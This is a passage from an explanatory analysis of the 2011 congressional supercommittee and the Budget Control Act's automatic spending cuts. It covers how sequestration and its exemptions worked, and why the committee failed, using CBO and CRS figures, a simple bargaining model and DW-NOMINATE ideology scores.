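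The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, so by January 2013 agencies would be three months into spending their 2013 money. The cut for that year therefore had to cancel funds Congress had already provided. It took the same percentage from every account that was not exempt and, within each account, from every "program, project, and activity", so an agency could not protect its most valuable project by closing its weakest one. OMB counted 897 accounts with money to cut and thousands of programs within them. The cut also applied to Congress's own offices, including CBO, which stood to lose about $4 million of its $44 million.

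From 2014 onward, the law lowered the caps on discretionary spending before Congress appropriated the money. CBO estimated that the 2014 defense cap would fall from $556 billion to about $501 billion, and the cap for other programs from $510 billion to about $472 billion. Congress could then choose which programs to cut. Across-the-board cuts to discretionary programs would return only if Congress exceeded the lower caps, the same penalty the Act already set for exceeding the original ones.

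Mandatory programs had no caps to lower, so they faced a uniform percentage cut every year. For 2016, OMB calculated that lower caps would take almost $54 billion from defense appropriations and $37 billion from other appropriations, while the percentage cuts would cancel nearly $19 billion of mandatory spending.

The change in method also weakened some of the exemptions. Yearly appropriations fund veterans' hospitals, which were exempt from the uniform cut in 2013. But from 2014 the lower caps covered all ordinary appropriations, including those for exempt programs, so the hospitals had to compete with other programs for a smaller total.

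The dollar cut stayed the same each year while the budget grew, so the percentage cuts would shrink. CBO expected the defense cut to fall from 10.0 percent in 2013 to 8.5 percent in 2021. The cut to other discretionary programs would fall faster, from 7.8 percent to 5.5 percent, because the 2 percent cut to Medicare would make up more of the nondefense half of the cuts as Medicare grew.

### What the law spared

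Most of the exemptions came from the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law, as later Congresses had amended it. The Congressional Research Service listed the largest exempt programs with their 2010 funding:

| Program | 2010 funding (billions) |
|---|---|
| Social Security | $701 |
| Medicaid | $293 |
| Federal employees' retirement and disability benefits | $157 |
| Veterans' programs | $124 |
| Military personnel, if the president chose to exempt them | $121 |
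| Tax credits that the Treasury pays out even to people who owe no tax | $109 |
| Food stamps | $69 |
| Supplemental Security Income, for poor people who are elderly or disabled | $51 |

The exemptions also covered interest on the debt, school meals, children's health insurance, cash welfare and Pell grants for college students, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget “Sequestration” and Selected Program Exemptions and Special Rules*. Medicare was only partly protected. Congress limited its cut to 2 percent, half the usual Gramm-Rudman maximum of 4 percent, and patients would keep the same benefits.

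While the supercommittee was negotiating, it was still unclear whether some programs were exempt from the cuts. One section of the law exempted every program run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, while another allowed a cut of up to 2 percent in veterans' medical care. In mid-November 2011 the Senate Budget Committee reported that OMB had not yet decided which section applied, and that some people thought Pell grants were in doubt too. OMB did not settle the veterans' question until April 2012.

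Agencies could not reduce federal employees' pay rates, but they could put staff on unpaid leave. OMB listed the salaries of members of Congress as exempt, though senators' office budgets would lose 8.2 percent.

The automatic cuts came with no tax increases because Republicans had refused to include them in the penalty. The closest equivalent was a higher fee on federal student loans, which would rise by the same percentage that most mandatory programs were cut. At 7.6 percent, a fee of 1 percent of the loan would become 1.076 percent. OMB expected this to raise $91 million, less than a thousandth of the year's savings.

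### Where the cuts fell instead

Exempting so much of the budget did not make the total any smaller. The Congressional Research Service compared each category's share of the 2014 budget with its share of the cuts:

| Type of spending | Share of budget | Share of cuts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt mandatory programs | 51% | 0% | None |
| Medicare, apart from exempt parts | 16% | 10% | 2.0% |
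| Defense, discretionary | 16% | 50% | 9.8% |
| Other programs, discretionary | 15% | 35% | 7.4% |
| Other mandatory programs | 2% | 5% | 7.4% |

Total spending in 2014 would fall by only about 2.5 percent, but discretionary programs, which made up less than a third of the budget, would take 85 percent of the cuts. (Defense's 16 percent is lower than the 20 percent House Democrats gave, probably because it leaves out war funding.)

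The limit on Medicare cuts meant deeper cuts to other nondefense programs. CBO estimated that Medicare would have lost $256 billion over nine years without the limit and $123 billion with it. The $133 billion difference shifted to other nondefense programs that could be cut, with $116 billion falling on discretionary programs and $17 billion on mandatory ones. That raised the 2013 cut to nondefense discretionary programs from about 5 percent to 7.8 percent.

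None of this $133 billion could move to the Pentagon, because each half had to produce its own $54.7 billion. Exempting one domestic program could therefore deepen the cuts to other domestic programs, but not to defense. Democrats had fought to protect benefit programs, and limiting the Medicare cut meant deeper cuts to education, medical research and food inspection.

### A $1.5 trillion goal and a $1.2 trillion penalty

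The $300 billion between the committee's goal and the amount needed to avoid the cuts came with a reward instead of a penalty. The president could raise the debt limit a second time by $1.2 trillion whatever the committee did. If a committee bill saved more than that, the increase would match the savings, up to $1.5 trillion. (Sending the states a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget would also have brought the full $1.5 trillion.)

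The size of the penalty therefore matched the smallest second increase in the debt limit. The Act's first round was similar, with $917 billion in savings from the caps and $900 billion in new borrowing. The Congressional Research Service described this matching as one of the Act's goals, and it is close to what Boehner had demanded in May. Republicans were thus promised their savings even if the committee failed, but the penalty was, on paper, no larger than the smallest deal that would avoid it. The automatic cuts could be worse than a deal only because of which programs they cut and how crudely they cut them.

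In practice they would save less than $1.2 trillion. CBO's estimate in September 2011 was about $1.06 trillion. After the cuts had begun, CRFB's *Super Committee Savings Target Was 150% of Sequestration* put the figure at about $1.0 trillion and accounted for the difference from the committee's goal:

| | Savings, 2012–2021 (billions) |
|---|---|
| The committee's goal | $1,500 |
| Intended difference between goal and penalty | −$300 |
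| Lower interest rates | −$60 |
| Delay between cancelling funds and spending less | −$80 |
| Side effects in mandatory programs | −$35 |
| Retirement-account provision | −$15 |
| **Savings from the automatic cuts** | **$1,010** |

The interest line reflects the Act's rule setting interest savings at 18 percent of the total, or $216 billion. In 2011 CBO expected only $169 billion, and it later lowered its forecasts of interest rates. Spending falls more slowly than funding because sequestration cancels an agency's authority to commit money, and agencies often pay the bills over several years. CBO expected a $94 billion cut in discretionary funding for 2013 to lower that year's spending by only $54 billion, and some of the savings from later cuts would not appear until after 2021.

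Most of the side effects came from Medicare. Patients' premiums cover a set share of the cost of doctors' services, so when the government pays doctors less, it also collects less in premiums. The last item dates from January 2013, when Congress paid for half of its change to the first year's cuts by letting more people move retirement savings into Roth accounts. They pay more tax up front and less later, and CRFB called the measure a gimmick. These four items total $190 billion, so most of the gap between the goal and the eventual savings was deliberate.

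### Credit for a smaller plan

Under the formula's first step, a committee bill that fell short of the savings target would still have reduced the penalty dollar for dollar. Savings in any other law would not have counted.

The Senate Budget Committee gave the example of a bill that saved $720 billion. That would leave $480 billion in savings to come from the automatic cuts. Subtracting the allowance for interest brings this to $394 billion, or $44 billion a year. Defense would lose 4 percent instead of 10, and other programs slightly less than 2 percent.

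About $720 billion was also the point at which a plan would begin to reduce Medicare's cut. Under a smaller plan, spreading the nondefense half of the cuts evenly would still take more than 2 percent from each program, so Medicare would still lose the full 2 percent and all the relief would go to other programs. The Republicans' $643 billion fallback of 18 November fell just short. By the same arithmetic, it would have reduced the 2013 defense cut to about 4.6 percent and the cut to most other nonexempt programs to about 2.6 percent, but Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors would still have been cut by the full 2 percent.

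Section 302 did not make clear who would measure a bill's savings. The Act required an estimate from CBO, but the Congressional Research Service thought the committee could probably use a different one to decide whether it had met the target. The savings also depended on the disputed choice of baseline. Extending the Bush tax cuts and relief from the alternative minimum tax, a parallel income tax, would cost $4.6 trillion on CBO's official baseline but nothing on one that assumed they would continue. The official baseline also assumed that war spending would keep pace with inflation for ten years, so a bill could claim savings from cuts to war spending that were likely anyway.

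The Senate Budget Committee expected any bill from the supercommittee to include instructions for OMB on how to count the bill's savings. Seven members who wanted to avoid the cuts could therefore have written a bill that met the target partly through favorable accounting. If Congress had passed the bill and the president had signed it, OMB would have had to accept that count.

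## The view that the penalty was too mild, too late and too easy to cancel

The automatic cuts may have failed to force a deal because Congress designed them badly. In *Five Reasons Why the Deficit Super Committee Failed*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gleckman argues that lawmakers never faced a serious penalty for failure. Thurber agrees, but Gleckman puts more weight on the Republicans' pledge against tax increases, and Thurber on the distance between the parties.

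In the earlier example, each party rated a deal at −4 and the penalty at −10, so a party would sign only if it thought the penalty was more than 40 percent likely. Critics of the design argue that the exemptions made the penalty less severe than −10, and that the long delay and the ease of repeal made it less likely to take effect.

### Thirteen months between the deadline and the cuts

More than thirteen months separated the committee's deadline from the first cuts. Gleckman compared this to telling a teenager who won't do tonight's homework that she will be grounded in 2013. Thurber makes the same point in very similar words, so his agreement adds little independent support. Eric Ueland, a lobbyist and former chief of staff to a Republican Senate majority leader, also thought the delay had probably weakened the push for a deal. He told Schatz, who covered the talks for Congressional Quarterly,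 that under the budget laws of the 1980s and 1990s, cuts came right after a missed target.

The 2012 election fell within those thirteen months, so each party could hope to rewrite the cuts on better terms. A party that won the White House and Congress could reshape both the automatic cuts and the expiring Bush tax cuts, as CBS News' *Lawmakers already taking aim at auto-cuts* pointed out. Jim Kessler of Third Way, a centrist Democratic group, called the delay "an eternity for Congress" in an Associated Press story carried by KPBS (2011). Hensarling, the committee's Republican co-chair, described it as time to find "a smarter way to do it," according to The Washington Times (2011).

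The delay also put the cuts well after the committee's November deadline, which it had to meet to get a guaranteed vote. By the time the cuts were close enough to worry people, any law to replace them would have to get past the filibuster again. Cuts due in December 2011 would have put pressure on members while they could still get a guaranteed vote.

Congress had a reason to delay the cuts, because the economy was weak. CBO director Douglas Elmendorf told the committee on 26 October that near-term spending cuts or tax increases would reduce output and employment, according to the U.S. Congress transcript. Immediate cuts would have put more pressure on the committee's members, but the weak economy would also have given Congress a defensible reason to suspend them.

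### Cuts that many groups could live with

Hospitals and doctors had reason to prefer that the committee fail, because the exemptions limited only the automatic cuts and not what the committee could propose. CBO expected the automatic cuts to reduce Medicare spending by $123 billion over nine years, but every offer reported before 18 November would have cut health programs by at least $275 billion over ten. Patients would have borne some of the larger cuts through higher premiums or a later eligibility age, but providers could not know how much.

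Health lobbyists saw this before the committee first met. *Health Industry Likely To Back Automatic Cuts Over New Budget Plan*, California Healthline's summary of a Reuters report, quoted the head of a group that defends Social Security and Medicare as saying that lobbyists were discussing how to "induce stalemate." One way was to encourage Republican members to hold firm against tax increases.

Other lobbyists thought they could not openly ask the committee to fail, and some wanted a deal. KFF Health News' *2 Percent Medicare Cut Nothing To Sneeze At* reported an estimate that the automatic cuts would cost hospitals $43 billion over ten years. In KFF Health News' *Health Industry Raising Alarms About Cuts To Medicare After Super Committee Failure*, a spokesman for Connecticut's nursing homes called the 2 percent cut a calamity but also the best outcome on offer, because the committee might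 have done worse. The cut could therefore hurt nursing homes badly without giving them a reason to want a deal.

Some Republicans welcomed much of the penalty. Senator Rand Paul said sequestration might be the only way to get any cuts. On the final weekend, according to Roll Call, Hensarling said the "good news" was that Republicans would get a dollar of spending cuts for every dollar added to the debt limit even without an agreement. Toomey called the cuts a "silver lining." By then Hensarling and Toomey had to explain the committee's failure, so they may have sounded more content than they had been during the talks.

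The cuts also made failure less alarming to investors. CBO's forecast already included $1.2 trillion in savings, from either a committee bill or the automatic cuts, so a deal of that size would not have lowered the forecast deficits. Elmendorf called the cuts "a backup plan." In mid-November, Schatz reported that Goldman Sachs had used the same reasoning when it told clients that the immediate consequences of failure looked limited. Without the automatic cuts, members might have worried more about a hostile reaction from bond investors.

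The committee's failure to use war savings also suggests that the cuts did not frighten its members much. The committee could have claimed savings by capping war spending, which CBO's forecast put at about $1.3 trillion over ten years even though Obama was bringing troops home. Thurber writes that this could have taken the committee almost to $1.2 trillion on paper. Members of both parties included war savings in their proposals, but the seven members needed for a majority never agreed on a bill based on them. They may have feared ridicule or a credit downgrade, but members desperate to avoid the cuts would probably have tried harder to use the war savings.

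### Moves to escape the cuts before the deadline

At the 26 October hearing, Dave Camp, one of the committee's Republicans, asked Elmendorf whether the Budget Control Act would stop Congress from changing the defense cuts. Elmendorf said it would not, because any Congress can reverse what an earlier one has done.

Other lawmakers had been looking for a way out since August. According to Thurber, ideas at that time included abolishing the committee before it could report and repealing the cuts if it failed. Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on 13 October to do both. ProPublica's *H.R.3201* (2011) lists 22 cosponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the House referred the bill to two committees. Also on 13 October, John McCain, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, promised to be among the first to "nullify" the defense cuts. Roll Call's *John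 McCain Wants to Reverse Defense Cut Trigger* (2011) quotes him as saying, "It's something we passed, we can reverse it."

Roll Call's *McCain, Graham Ask Pentagon to Weigh Military Costs of Super Committee Failure* (2011) reported that by 3 November McCain and his fellow Republican senator Lindsey Graham were preparing a proposal. Graham's draft would have replaced the defense cuts with a 5 percent cut across the government and a 10 percent pay cut for members of Congress, Steinhauer and Pear (2011) reported in the New York Times. House members were working on similar bills. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, predicted that the automatic cuts would "never take place." Raúl Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, argued that if Congress spared defense it should consider sparing everything else, according to *Trigger-unhappy lawmakers eye exit* (2011).

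Before the deadline, four of the six Republicans on the supercommittee publicly raised the possibility of changing the penalty. Jon Kyl said repeatedly that he would not let the defense cuts happen. On 13 November, Toomey thought it "very likely" that Congress would reconsider how it distributed the cuts, according to Government Executive's *Sequestration isn't a sure thing* (2011). Hensarling had also raised the possibility when he hoped for a smarter way, as had Camp in his question to Elmendorf.

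Kyl, Toomey and Hensarling all wanted to keep the $1.2 trillion total but take less of it from the Pentagon. A Republican who expected this change could refuse a deal and look forward to spending cuts that fell mostly on domestic programs, so the penalty would no longer threaten both sides.

Doubt that the cuts would take effect could alone have prevented a deal. In the example, a party that thinks the cuts are only 30 percent likely expects to lose 3 by refusing and 4 by signing. Lawmakers had some grounds for doubt, because Congress had reduced or overturned four of the five earlier sequestrations listed by the Peterson-Pew Commission on Budget Reform.

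But repeal was harder than McCain made it sound. It required a new law, and Obama told the co-chairs by phone on 11 November that he would not accept even a partial rollback. Reid also refused, and Boehner said he felt bound by the cuts. Senate Democratic aides were confident that they could block any attempt to spare defense without a wider debt deal, according to Roll Call's *Panetta Arms Foes of Cuts to Defense* (2011). Until the election, then, canceling the cuts would take the kind of bipartisan agreement that the committee could not reach. Garamendi was wrong, because the cuts did begin in March 2013, but the members had to decide in November 2011 without knowing whether they would. Nobody polled the members on how likely they thought the cuts were.

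### How the penalty compared with expert advice

The Budget Control Act followed some of the advice on designing penalties that the Peterson-Pew Commission had published in April 2011:

| Commission's advice | What Congress did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a forcing penalty quickly, perhaps along with a debt-limit increase | Passed both in the same law | Yes |
| Apply the penalty immediately | Set the first cuts for 17 months after the law passed | No |
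| Test each year whether Congress has saved enough | Set one test, in January 2012, followed by nine years of cuts | No |
| Judge Congress by estimated savings, not later budget results | Based the penalty on the estimated savings in a committee bill | Yes |
| Include all types of spending and revenue, including tax breaks | Exempted most benefit programs and all taxes | No |
| Limit the penalty to 1 percent of the economy in any year | Set cuts of $109 billion a year, or about 0.7 percent | Yes |
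| Reduce the penalty if Congress achieves part of the savings | Gave credit for a smaller committee bill | Yes |
| Give Congress another chance to act before the cuts | Left 13 months, but without a new guaranteed vote | Partly |

The commission wanted a penalty that was "harsh but not too harsh." The automatic cuts were moderate in total by the commission's own limit, but the formula concentrated them on defense. As a result, the Pentagon's supporters had a strong reason to seek repeal, and many other groups had little reason to seek a deal.

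A broader penalty could have avoided both problems. The commission suggested taking two dollars from spending for every dollar from revenue, with the revenue perhaps coming from a surcharge on everyone's tax bill. In 2011 the government spent about $3.6 trillion and collected about $2.3 trillion. At those levels, a $109 billion penalty would have taken roughly 2 percent of spending and 1.6 percent of revenue. Nearly every voter would have noticed, but no program would have faced a cut as deep as the one that alarmed the Pentagon.

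However, the parties would have had to agree on this penalty too. It might have worked because it would have threatened what each side had insisted on protecting in July 2011, but for the same reason neither side would have voted for it.

### Why a harsher penalty might not have worked

A harsher penalty also gives Congress more reason to cancel it. The Peterson-Pew Commission warned that legislators would probably override a penalty that was too large. Even without repealing it, they could avoid it through emergency exceptions or optimistic forecasts.

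Sloan (2011), in *'Supercommittee' failure is something we could have averted*, made a similar argument in Fortune two weeks before the deadline. He compared the defense cuts to a doomsday device that nobody sane would set off, and predicted that Washington would end up with few cuts or none. He thought Congress might have accepted a milder penalty, such as small program cuts and a retroactive 20 percent cut in its own pay. The Constitution would have prevented the pay cut, because a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election. Sloan was wrong that the cuts would never happen, which shows that a harsh penalty can survive, but the committee needed to believe in advance that this one would.

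If Congress doubled the penalty in the example from −10 to −20, a party would sign if it thought the penalty more than 20 percent likely to take effect. If the party still puts the chance at 30 percent, its expected loss from refusing is 6, so it signs. But if the harsher penalty makes repeal so attractive that the chance falls to 15 percent, the expected loss is 3, the same as before. Doubling the penalty adds pressure to sign only if it cuts the probability by less than half.

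The reaction to Defense Secretary Leon Panetta's warnings shows how this could happen. On 14 November he wrote to McCain and Graham that the cuts would be "devastating" and could leave the country with its smallest ground force since 1940. Rob Portman, a Republican on the committee, hoped the letter would focus everybody's attention. Graham used it to argue that Obama should abandon the cuts. Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had been trying to avoid this problem for weeks. He compared the cuts to a nuclear weapon, called them "a useful threat," and objected to any talk of removing them because it would take the pressure off.

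One answer is to start with a small penalty and increase it over time, an option the Peterson-Pew Commission also described. Suppose the penalty is −2 in the first year, −4 in the second and −6 in the third, and both parties think each step is 90 percent likely. If they look only one year ahead, their expected loss from refusing is 1.8 in the first year and 3.6 in the second, less than the 4 they would lose by accepting the deal. In the third year the expected loss rises to 5.4, so they sign. The early steps are small enough for Congress to tolerate, and carrying them out may persuade people that the later ones will follow.

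The Budget Control Act's percentage cuts would instead shrink over time, and the supercommittee had only one chance to act. A growing penalty needs a deciding body that can try again each year, preferably with a new guaranteed vote. Staging the penalty makes it easier to sustain but delays agreement, so it would probably not have produced a deal by November 2011. Congress might still have canceled the later steps once they began to hurt.

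The threat of default that summer had been immediate and broad, yet even then the parties agreed only on spending caps and put off decisions on taxes and benefit programs. The comparison is imperfect because they could raise the debt limit without settling those questions. Still, it is some reason to doubt that better timing and broader cuts would have been enough. In early November Jeff Sessions, the Alabama Republican, warned Democrats not to expect his party to accept a big tax increase just to escape cuts it found unacceptable.

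## The view that the parties were too far apart for any penalty to work

If Sessions was right about his party, a better penalty would not have helped. In the earlier example, each party rated the deal at −4, so a penalty of −10 could push both to sign. Suppose instead that Republicans rate even the best deal they could get from Democrats at −15. They would then refuse even if they were certain the cuts would happen, because −10 is better than −15.

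The 15 has to be the loss from the best deal available, though, not just from the first one proposed. Suppose a plan would make Republicans lose 15 and Democrats lose 4, and negotiators can shift losses between the parties one for one. Moving 5.5 to the Democrats leaves each side losing 9.5, and both sign to avoid a certain loss of 10 from the automatic cuts. A deal is impossible only if the two losses total more than 20, because every division then leaves at least one party better off refusing. If both sides think the cuts are only 60 percent likely, each expects to lose 6 without a deal, and the limit falls to 12. Whether a deal existed therefore depends on every plan the committee could have written and on how likely its members thought the cuts were.

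Gleckman thought there had been little chance of a deal because the parties had "theological differences" about what government is for. Thurber thought the biggest single cause of the failure was almost certainly the Republicans' refusal to compromise on taxes, together with the Democrats' insistence on tying spending cuts to tax increases.

### The tax pledge and the Democrats' condition

Most Republicans in Congress had signed a pledge not to raise taxes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super committee fails to agree on deficit-reduction plan* (2011). Americans for Tax Reform, a group run by the conservative activist Grover Norquist, collected the signatures. The pledge had no legal force, but Fulwood pointed out in *Did We Really Expect the Super Committee to Succeed?* that members who broke it risked a primary challenge at the next election. McManus (2011), in *The super committee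 that wasn't*, called resistance to tax increases the one core principle that had held the Republican Party together for a decade.

Toomey's plan would have lowered tax rates, but Espo (2011) reported in *Super failure* that some Republicans still said it violated the pledge and that neither McConnell nor Cantor would endorse it in public. In *Not So Super*, the Republican congressman Joe Pitts called the plan risky. He wrote that many conservative groups would oppose any deal with more revenue, and that the plan might not have passed either chamber.

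Democrats would accept large savings from Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security only in return for substantial new taxes, including higher rates for top earners. Benefit cuts were the main thing they had to trade, and even offering them conditionally drew opposition. Kerry said there were demonstrations outside his office. According to Espo, two of the committee's six Democrats refused to back a plan from Baucus to save about $3 trillion because it would have slowed the growth of Social Security payments. Baucus dropped that part from his next offer.

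The dispute over how Medicare should work was harder to settle than one over a dollar amount. In the Wall Street Journal article that rc8222 reposted, Hensarling wrote that Republicans first proposed the House budget's plan, under which new retirees from 2022 would have chosen a private health plan and received a payment toward its cost. Republicans then offered to negotiate over a version by Alice Rivlin, a budget director under President Clinton, and Pete Domenici, a former Republican senator, which kept traditional Medicare as one of the choices. Democrats rejected both. In her office's *Pelosi Statement Joint Select Committee Deficit Reduction* (2011), Pelosi described the Republican position as "repealing the Medicare guarantee."

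Voters gave members little reason to take these risks. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group, cites a September 2011 poll in which 38 percent of adults wanted only spending cuts, 31 percent wanted only tax increases, and 17 percent wanted both. But support for a mixture depended heavily on the question. In a National Journal survey that Thurber cites, people preferred a plan of spending cuts and taxes on the wealthy to one of cuts alone, by 49 percent to 44.

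### Where the twelve members stood

Political scientists measure the distance between legislators with DW-NOMINATE scores, which they calculate from recorded votes. The method places members close together if they usually vote the same way and far apart if they usually don't. Its main dimension concerns the size and power of government and runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), as Joyce and Meyers explain in *The Problem and the Process Are Both Problems*. They report that in 2017–18 the average House Democrat scored −0.39 and the average House Republican +0.49.

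Senators and representatives vote on different bills, so their ordinary voting scores cannot be compared across chambers. Common Space scores put both chambers on one scale by using the voting records of people who have served in both. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, used 650 such legislators and gave each member of Congress a single position for their whole career.

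Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University and the Brookings Institution, plotted the twelve members on an earlier release of this scale in The Monkey Cage's *Mapping the Super Committee* (2011). She found nobody in the middle, and the gap between the parties on the committee was as wide as it was in Congress. In *The Supercommittee's ideal points*, Masket (2011) used a different set of estimates with a wider scale and concluded that the members "should agree on approximately nothing." All six Democrats fell between −1.5 and −0.5 and all six Republicans between 0.5 and 1.5, so the gap between the parties was at least as wide as the spread within either one.

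On Masket's figures, each party's delegation had three members to the left of the party average and three to the right, so the leaders had not picked a committee of extremists. The co-chairs were further from the center. On similar estimates, Murray ranked around ninth among the most liberal senators and Hensarling around sixth among the most conservative representatives, though The Monkey Cage's *Where the Super Committee's Members Stand* (2011) warned against trusting the exact ranks.

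Loyalty seems to have mattered more than ideology in the selection. "Mavericks need not have applied!" Binder wrote in a *Web Chat* that September. She expected members' own policy views to matter, but only within limits their leaders would accept. In another *Web Chat*, after the committee failed, Ron Haskins, also of Brookings, said that Republicans who wanted a deal would have appointed Senator Tom Coburn, and that Democrats would have appointed Senator Mark Warner. Both men belonged to the Gang of Six, three senators from each party who had agreed in July on the outline of a plan with tax increases and benefit cuts, but the leaders appointed none of the six.

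Party leaders chose several people who had already failed to agree. Four members had voted against the Bowles-Simpson plan in 2010, and three others, Kyl, Clyburn and Van Hollen, had taken part in Biden's unsuccessful talks, as The Washington Times (2011) noted. "These people must be sick of each other," said Robert Bixby, who ran a group that campaigned for lower deficits. The Republican votes against Bowles-Simpson, at least, are a fairly direct sign that the parties were far apart. According to the Manhattan Institute, House Republicans objected that the plan raised taxes too much and did too little to change Medicare and Medicaid, and they had the same complaints in 2011.

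The scores are weaker evidence. They show how often members vote on opposite sides, but not how any of them would have ranked a particular plan against the automatic cuts. A score that covers a whole career also can't reflect a change of mind during eleven weeks of talks. And members who are far apart sometimes agree. Julio Suarez, a reader who repeated Binder's exercise, reported in a comment on her post that the Gang of Six, which did reach an agreement, was more polarized than the supercommittee. But that agreement was only an outline, and the Gang's members had volunteered.

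Binder herself used the scores cautiously. Congress had passed several difficult economic measures, including the August debt-limit deal, with support from the center and opposition from both the left and the right. She guessed that any agreement would likewise leave out Becerra and Clyburn on the left and Toomey and Hensarling on the right. She was partly right, since by early November six members were negotiating without Becerra and Clyburn, according to The Nation's *Progressives on Supercommittee Marginalized Amidst Deficit Theater*. But Toomey, whom she had expected to hold out, wrote the plan that brought the parties closest.

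### Smyth and Bianco's search for a plan that could pass

Two other political scientists, Regina Smyth and William Bianco, asked which plans could win a majority in both chambers. Sides (2011) published a summary of their paper, *Uncovering a Deal?*, in *On Potential Deals in the Super-Committee* on 8 November, the day after Toomey made his offer.

Their method relies on a concept called the uncovered set. If plans differed only in how large they made the government, majority rule would favor the plan closest to the legislator in the middle. Smyth and Bianco placed legislators on two dimensions, where there is usually no such winner, because for almost any plan some majority prefers another. The uncovered set narrows the possibilities to the plans that no other plan covers. Plan A covers plan B if a majority prefers A to B and every plan that can beat A can also beat B. Legislators who think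 ahead have no reason to settle on B, since A beats it and is no easier to beat. The uncovered set tends to lie near the center of a chamber's opinion.

The Republican House and the Democratic Senate had different political centers. Smyth and Bianco found that the committee could produce many different deals, but that none could pass both chambers unless some legislators voted for a plan they disliked. They thought only two kinds of deal were plausible. House Republican leaders might accommodate moderate Senate Democrats if they expected voters to blame their party for failure and thought the political damage would be too great. If both parties instead cared mainly about policy, the threat of the cuts would probably push Democrats into giving House Republicans most of what they wanted.

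Each proposal to cancel the defense cuts made the first kind less likely. Smyth and Bianco thought this left Republican leaders with a dilemma, because canceling the cuts would spare the Pentagon but weaken the party's bargaining position.

Either deal would have needed side payments, which are favors that persuade legislators to support a bill they oppose on its merits. In the example, a favor worth 6 would raise the deal's value to Republicans from −15 to −9, and they would sign if they thought the cuts were more than 90 percent likely. Party leaders control most of these favors. In a passage Thurber quotes, Smyth and Bianco list committee posts, campaign contributions, joint appearances and small changes to the bill. Leaders' whips find out which members can be persuaded and what they want. A leader's endorsement also helps members defend their votes to angry voters.

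The Budget Control Act let a bill reach the floor without the leaders' help, but it gave no one else the job of gathering votes. It also banned amendments, so any change to win over a reluctant member had to go in before the committee finished. Smyth and Bianco concluded that leaders were central to the process from beginning to end because no plan could pass without them, although Thurber cites their paper as an argument that the leaders had little influence.

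Their paper only partly supports the view that no deal was possible. It describes two possible deals, and three days after Sides published the summary, Murray moved toward the second kind by accepting the totals in Toomey's plan. But their model covers votes in the House and Senate, and the talks broke down before any plan reached a vote.

The guaranteed vote may even have made members more cautious. Binder told Schatz that without a filibuster to block the vote, the stakes may have been too high. In July she had warned in Brookings' *Congressional Super Committees* that Congress usually promises such votes when the parties already broadly agree on what to do and how. The parties did not have that agreement on taxes and Medicare.

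### Whether the leaders should have done more

Thurber complains that neither Obama nor the four congressional leaders pushed hard in public for an agreement. He offers several possible reasons: they thought the committee would work best if left alone, they had tried private pressure without success, they did not want a deal, or they expected to gain by blaming the other party.

Obama sent the committee his own proposals in September and then traveled to Asia as the talks intensified. The columnist Michael Gerson argued that major budget deals need presidential pressure and that Obama had offered little more than a few phone calls and "tepid public statements." Derek Thompson of The Atlantic replied that Republicans opposed whatever Obama suggested and he could not have talked them out of their pledge. The Week's *No deal on deficit reduction* quotes both. Haskins guessed that Obama had made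 a political choice, because supporting tax increases and Medicare cuts could have hurt him in 2012.

There is some evidence that Obama was sensible to stay away. According to the Manhattan Institute, congressional Republicans had supported a bipartisan deficit commission and then voted it down once he endorsed it. The institute also concludes from its history of budget talks that they have not gone well when a president takes part in person. But Obama did not stay out entirely. Hensarling complained that he had not shown leadership, but also that he had threatened to veto any plan to control spending that did not come with a large tax increase.

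The congressional leaders were more involved than they appeared. Schatz reported that Boehner publicly urged a deal, while McConnell kept his distance and seemed to think it would require too much of his party. Smyth and Bianco noted that members consulted their leaders frequently, and aides to Reid and Boehner took over negotiations on 18 November. The Manhattan Institute nevertheless said that members lacked guidance from their leaders. Both accounts can be true if the leaders were involved enough to block a plan they disliked but never told members what they would support.

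More pressure from the leaders would probably not have closed the gap on taxes. Boehner had been willing to accept $800 billion in revenue that summer, and his own members were the main obstacle. His experience suggests that the leaders held back partly because the parties were so far apart.

### How the members explained it

Hensarling wrote that the committee could not bridge "two dramatically competing visions of the role government should play in a free society." Murray, by contrast, told CNN the day before the committee gave up that there was "one sticking divide," over the Bush tax cuts (*Sen. Murray*, 2011). Afterwards she told The Spokesman-Review that the members had been able to agree on everything except revenue.

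Other members blamed particular people or demands. Kerry called Norquist "the 13th member of the supercommittee." Kyl said that Democrats would never reform benefit programs and that they demanded $1.3 trillion in new taxes whatever Republicans proposed. Espo pointed out that Democrats had made at least two offers with smaller tax increases.

Murray's claim to have settled everything but revenue does not fit the dispute over Medicare's structure. Hensarling's explanation fits it better, but it also makes the failure look inevitable, which suited him as co-chair of the committee that had just failed. He said Murray and the other Democrats had negotiated in good faith, but he blamed their terms and their divisions, quoting Clyburn's remark that the Democrats "never coalesced around a plan." The two co-chairs agreed on the central point, that neither party would accept the other's terms for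 trading higher taxes for health savings.

### Signs that a smaller deal was possible

A plan needed seven votes to reach the floor, so one defector was enough, and the most likely was Baucus. With his vote, the six Republicans would have had enough votes for Toomey's plan. Masket noted that on the Common Space scores, Baucus was more of a moderate outlier in his party than any of the Republicans were in theirs. Schatz reported that Toomey had drawn Baucus into discussions, and that other Democrats then publicly insisted Baucus would not join such a deal.

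To become law, the plan needed to pass the Senate and get Obama's signature. Republicans had 47 senators, so they needed at least four Democrats even if every Republican voted yes. They might have won those four votes, since Schatz found that plenty of Democratic senators facing difficult elections favored a large deal. But Obama had little reason to sign a plan that made the top tax cuts permanent.

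Both parties also made concessions during the talks, which is hard to explain if neither could give up anything. Six signers of the tax pledge offered new revenue, and the Democrats reduced their demand from $1.3 trillion to $400 billion. But each party could make concessions and still offer less than the other needed, and the dispute over the expiring tax cuts hid a gap of more than $800 billion.

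The Republicans' last, smaller package is better evidence against the view. The Manhattan Institute describes the package's savings from minor benefit programs as bipartisan and not very controversial, and notes that they returned in the budget deals of 2013 and 2015. Congress could evidently agree on such measures. Democrats rejected the package in November 2011 because it contained almost no new taxes, and perhaps also because they expected better terms once the Bush tax cuts were about to expire. That expectation would have given them a reason to wait even if the parties were not hopelessly far apart.

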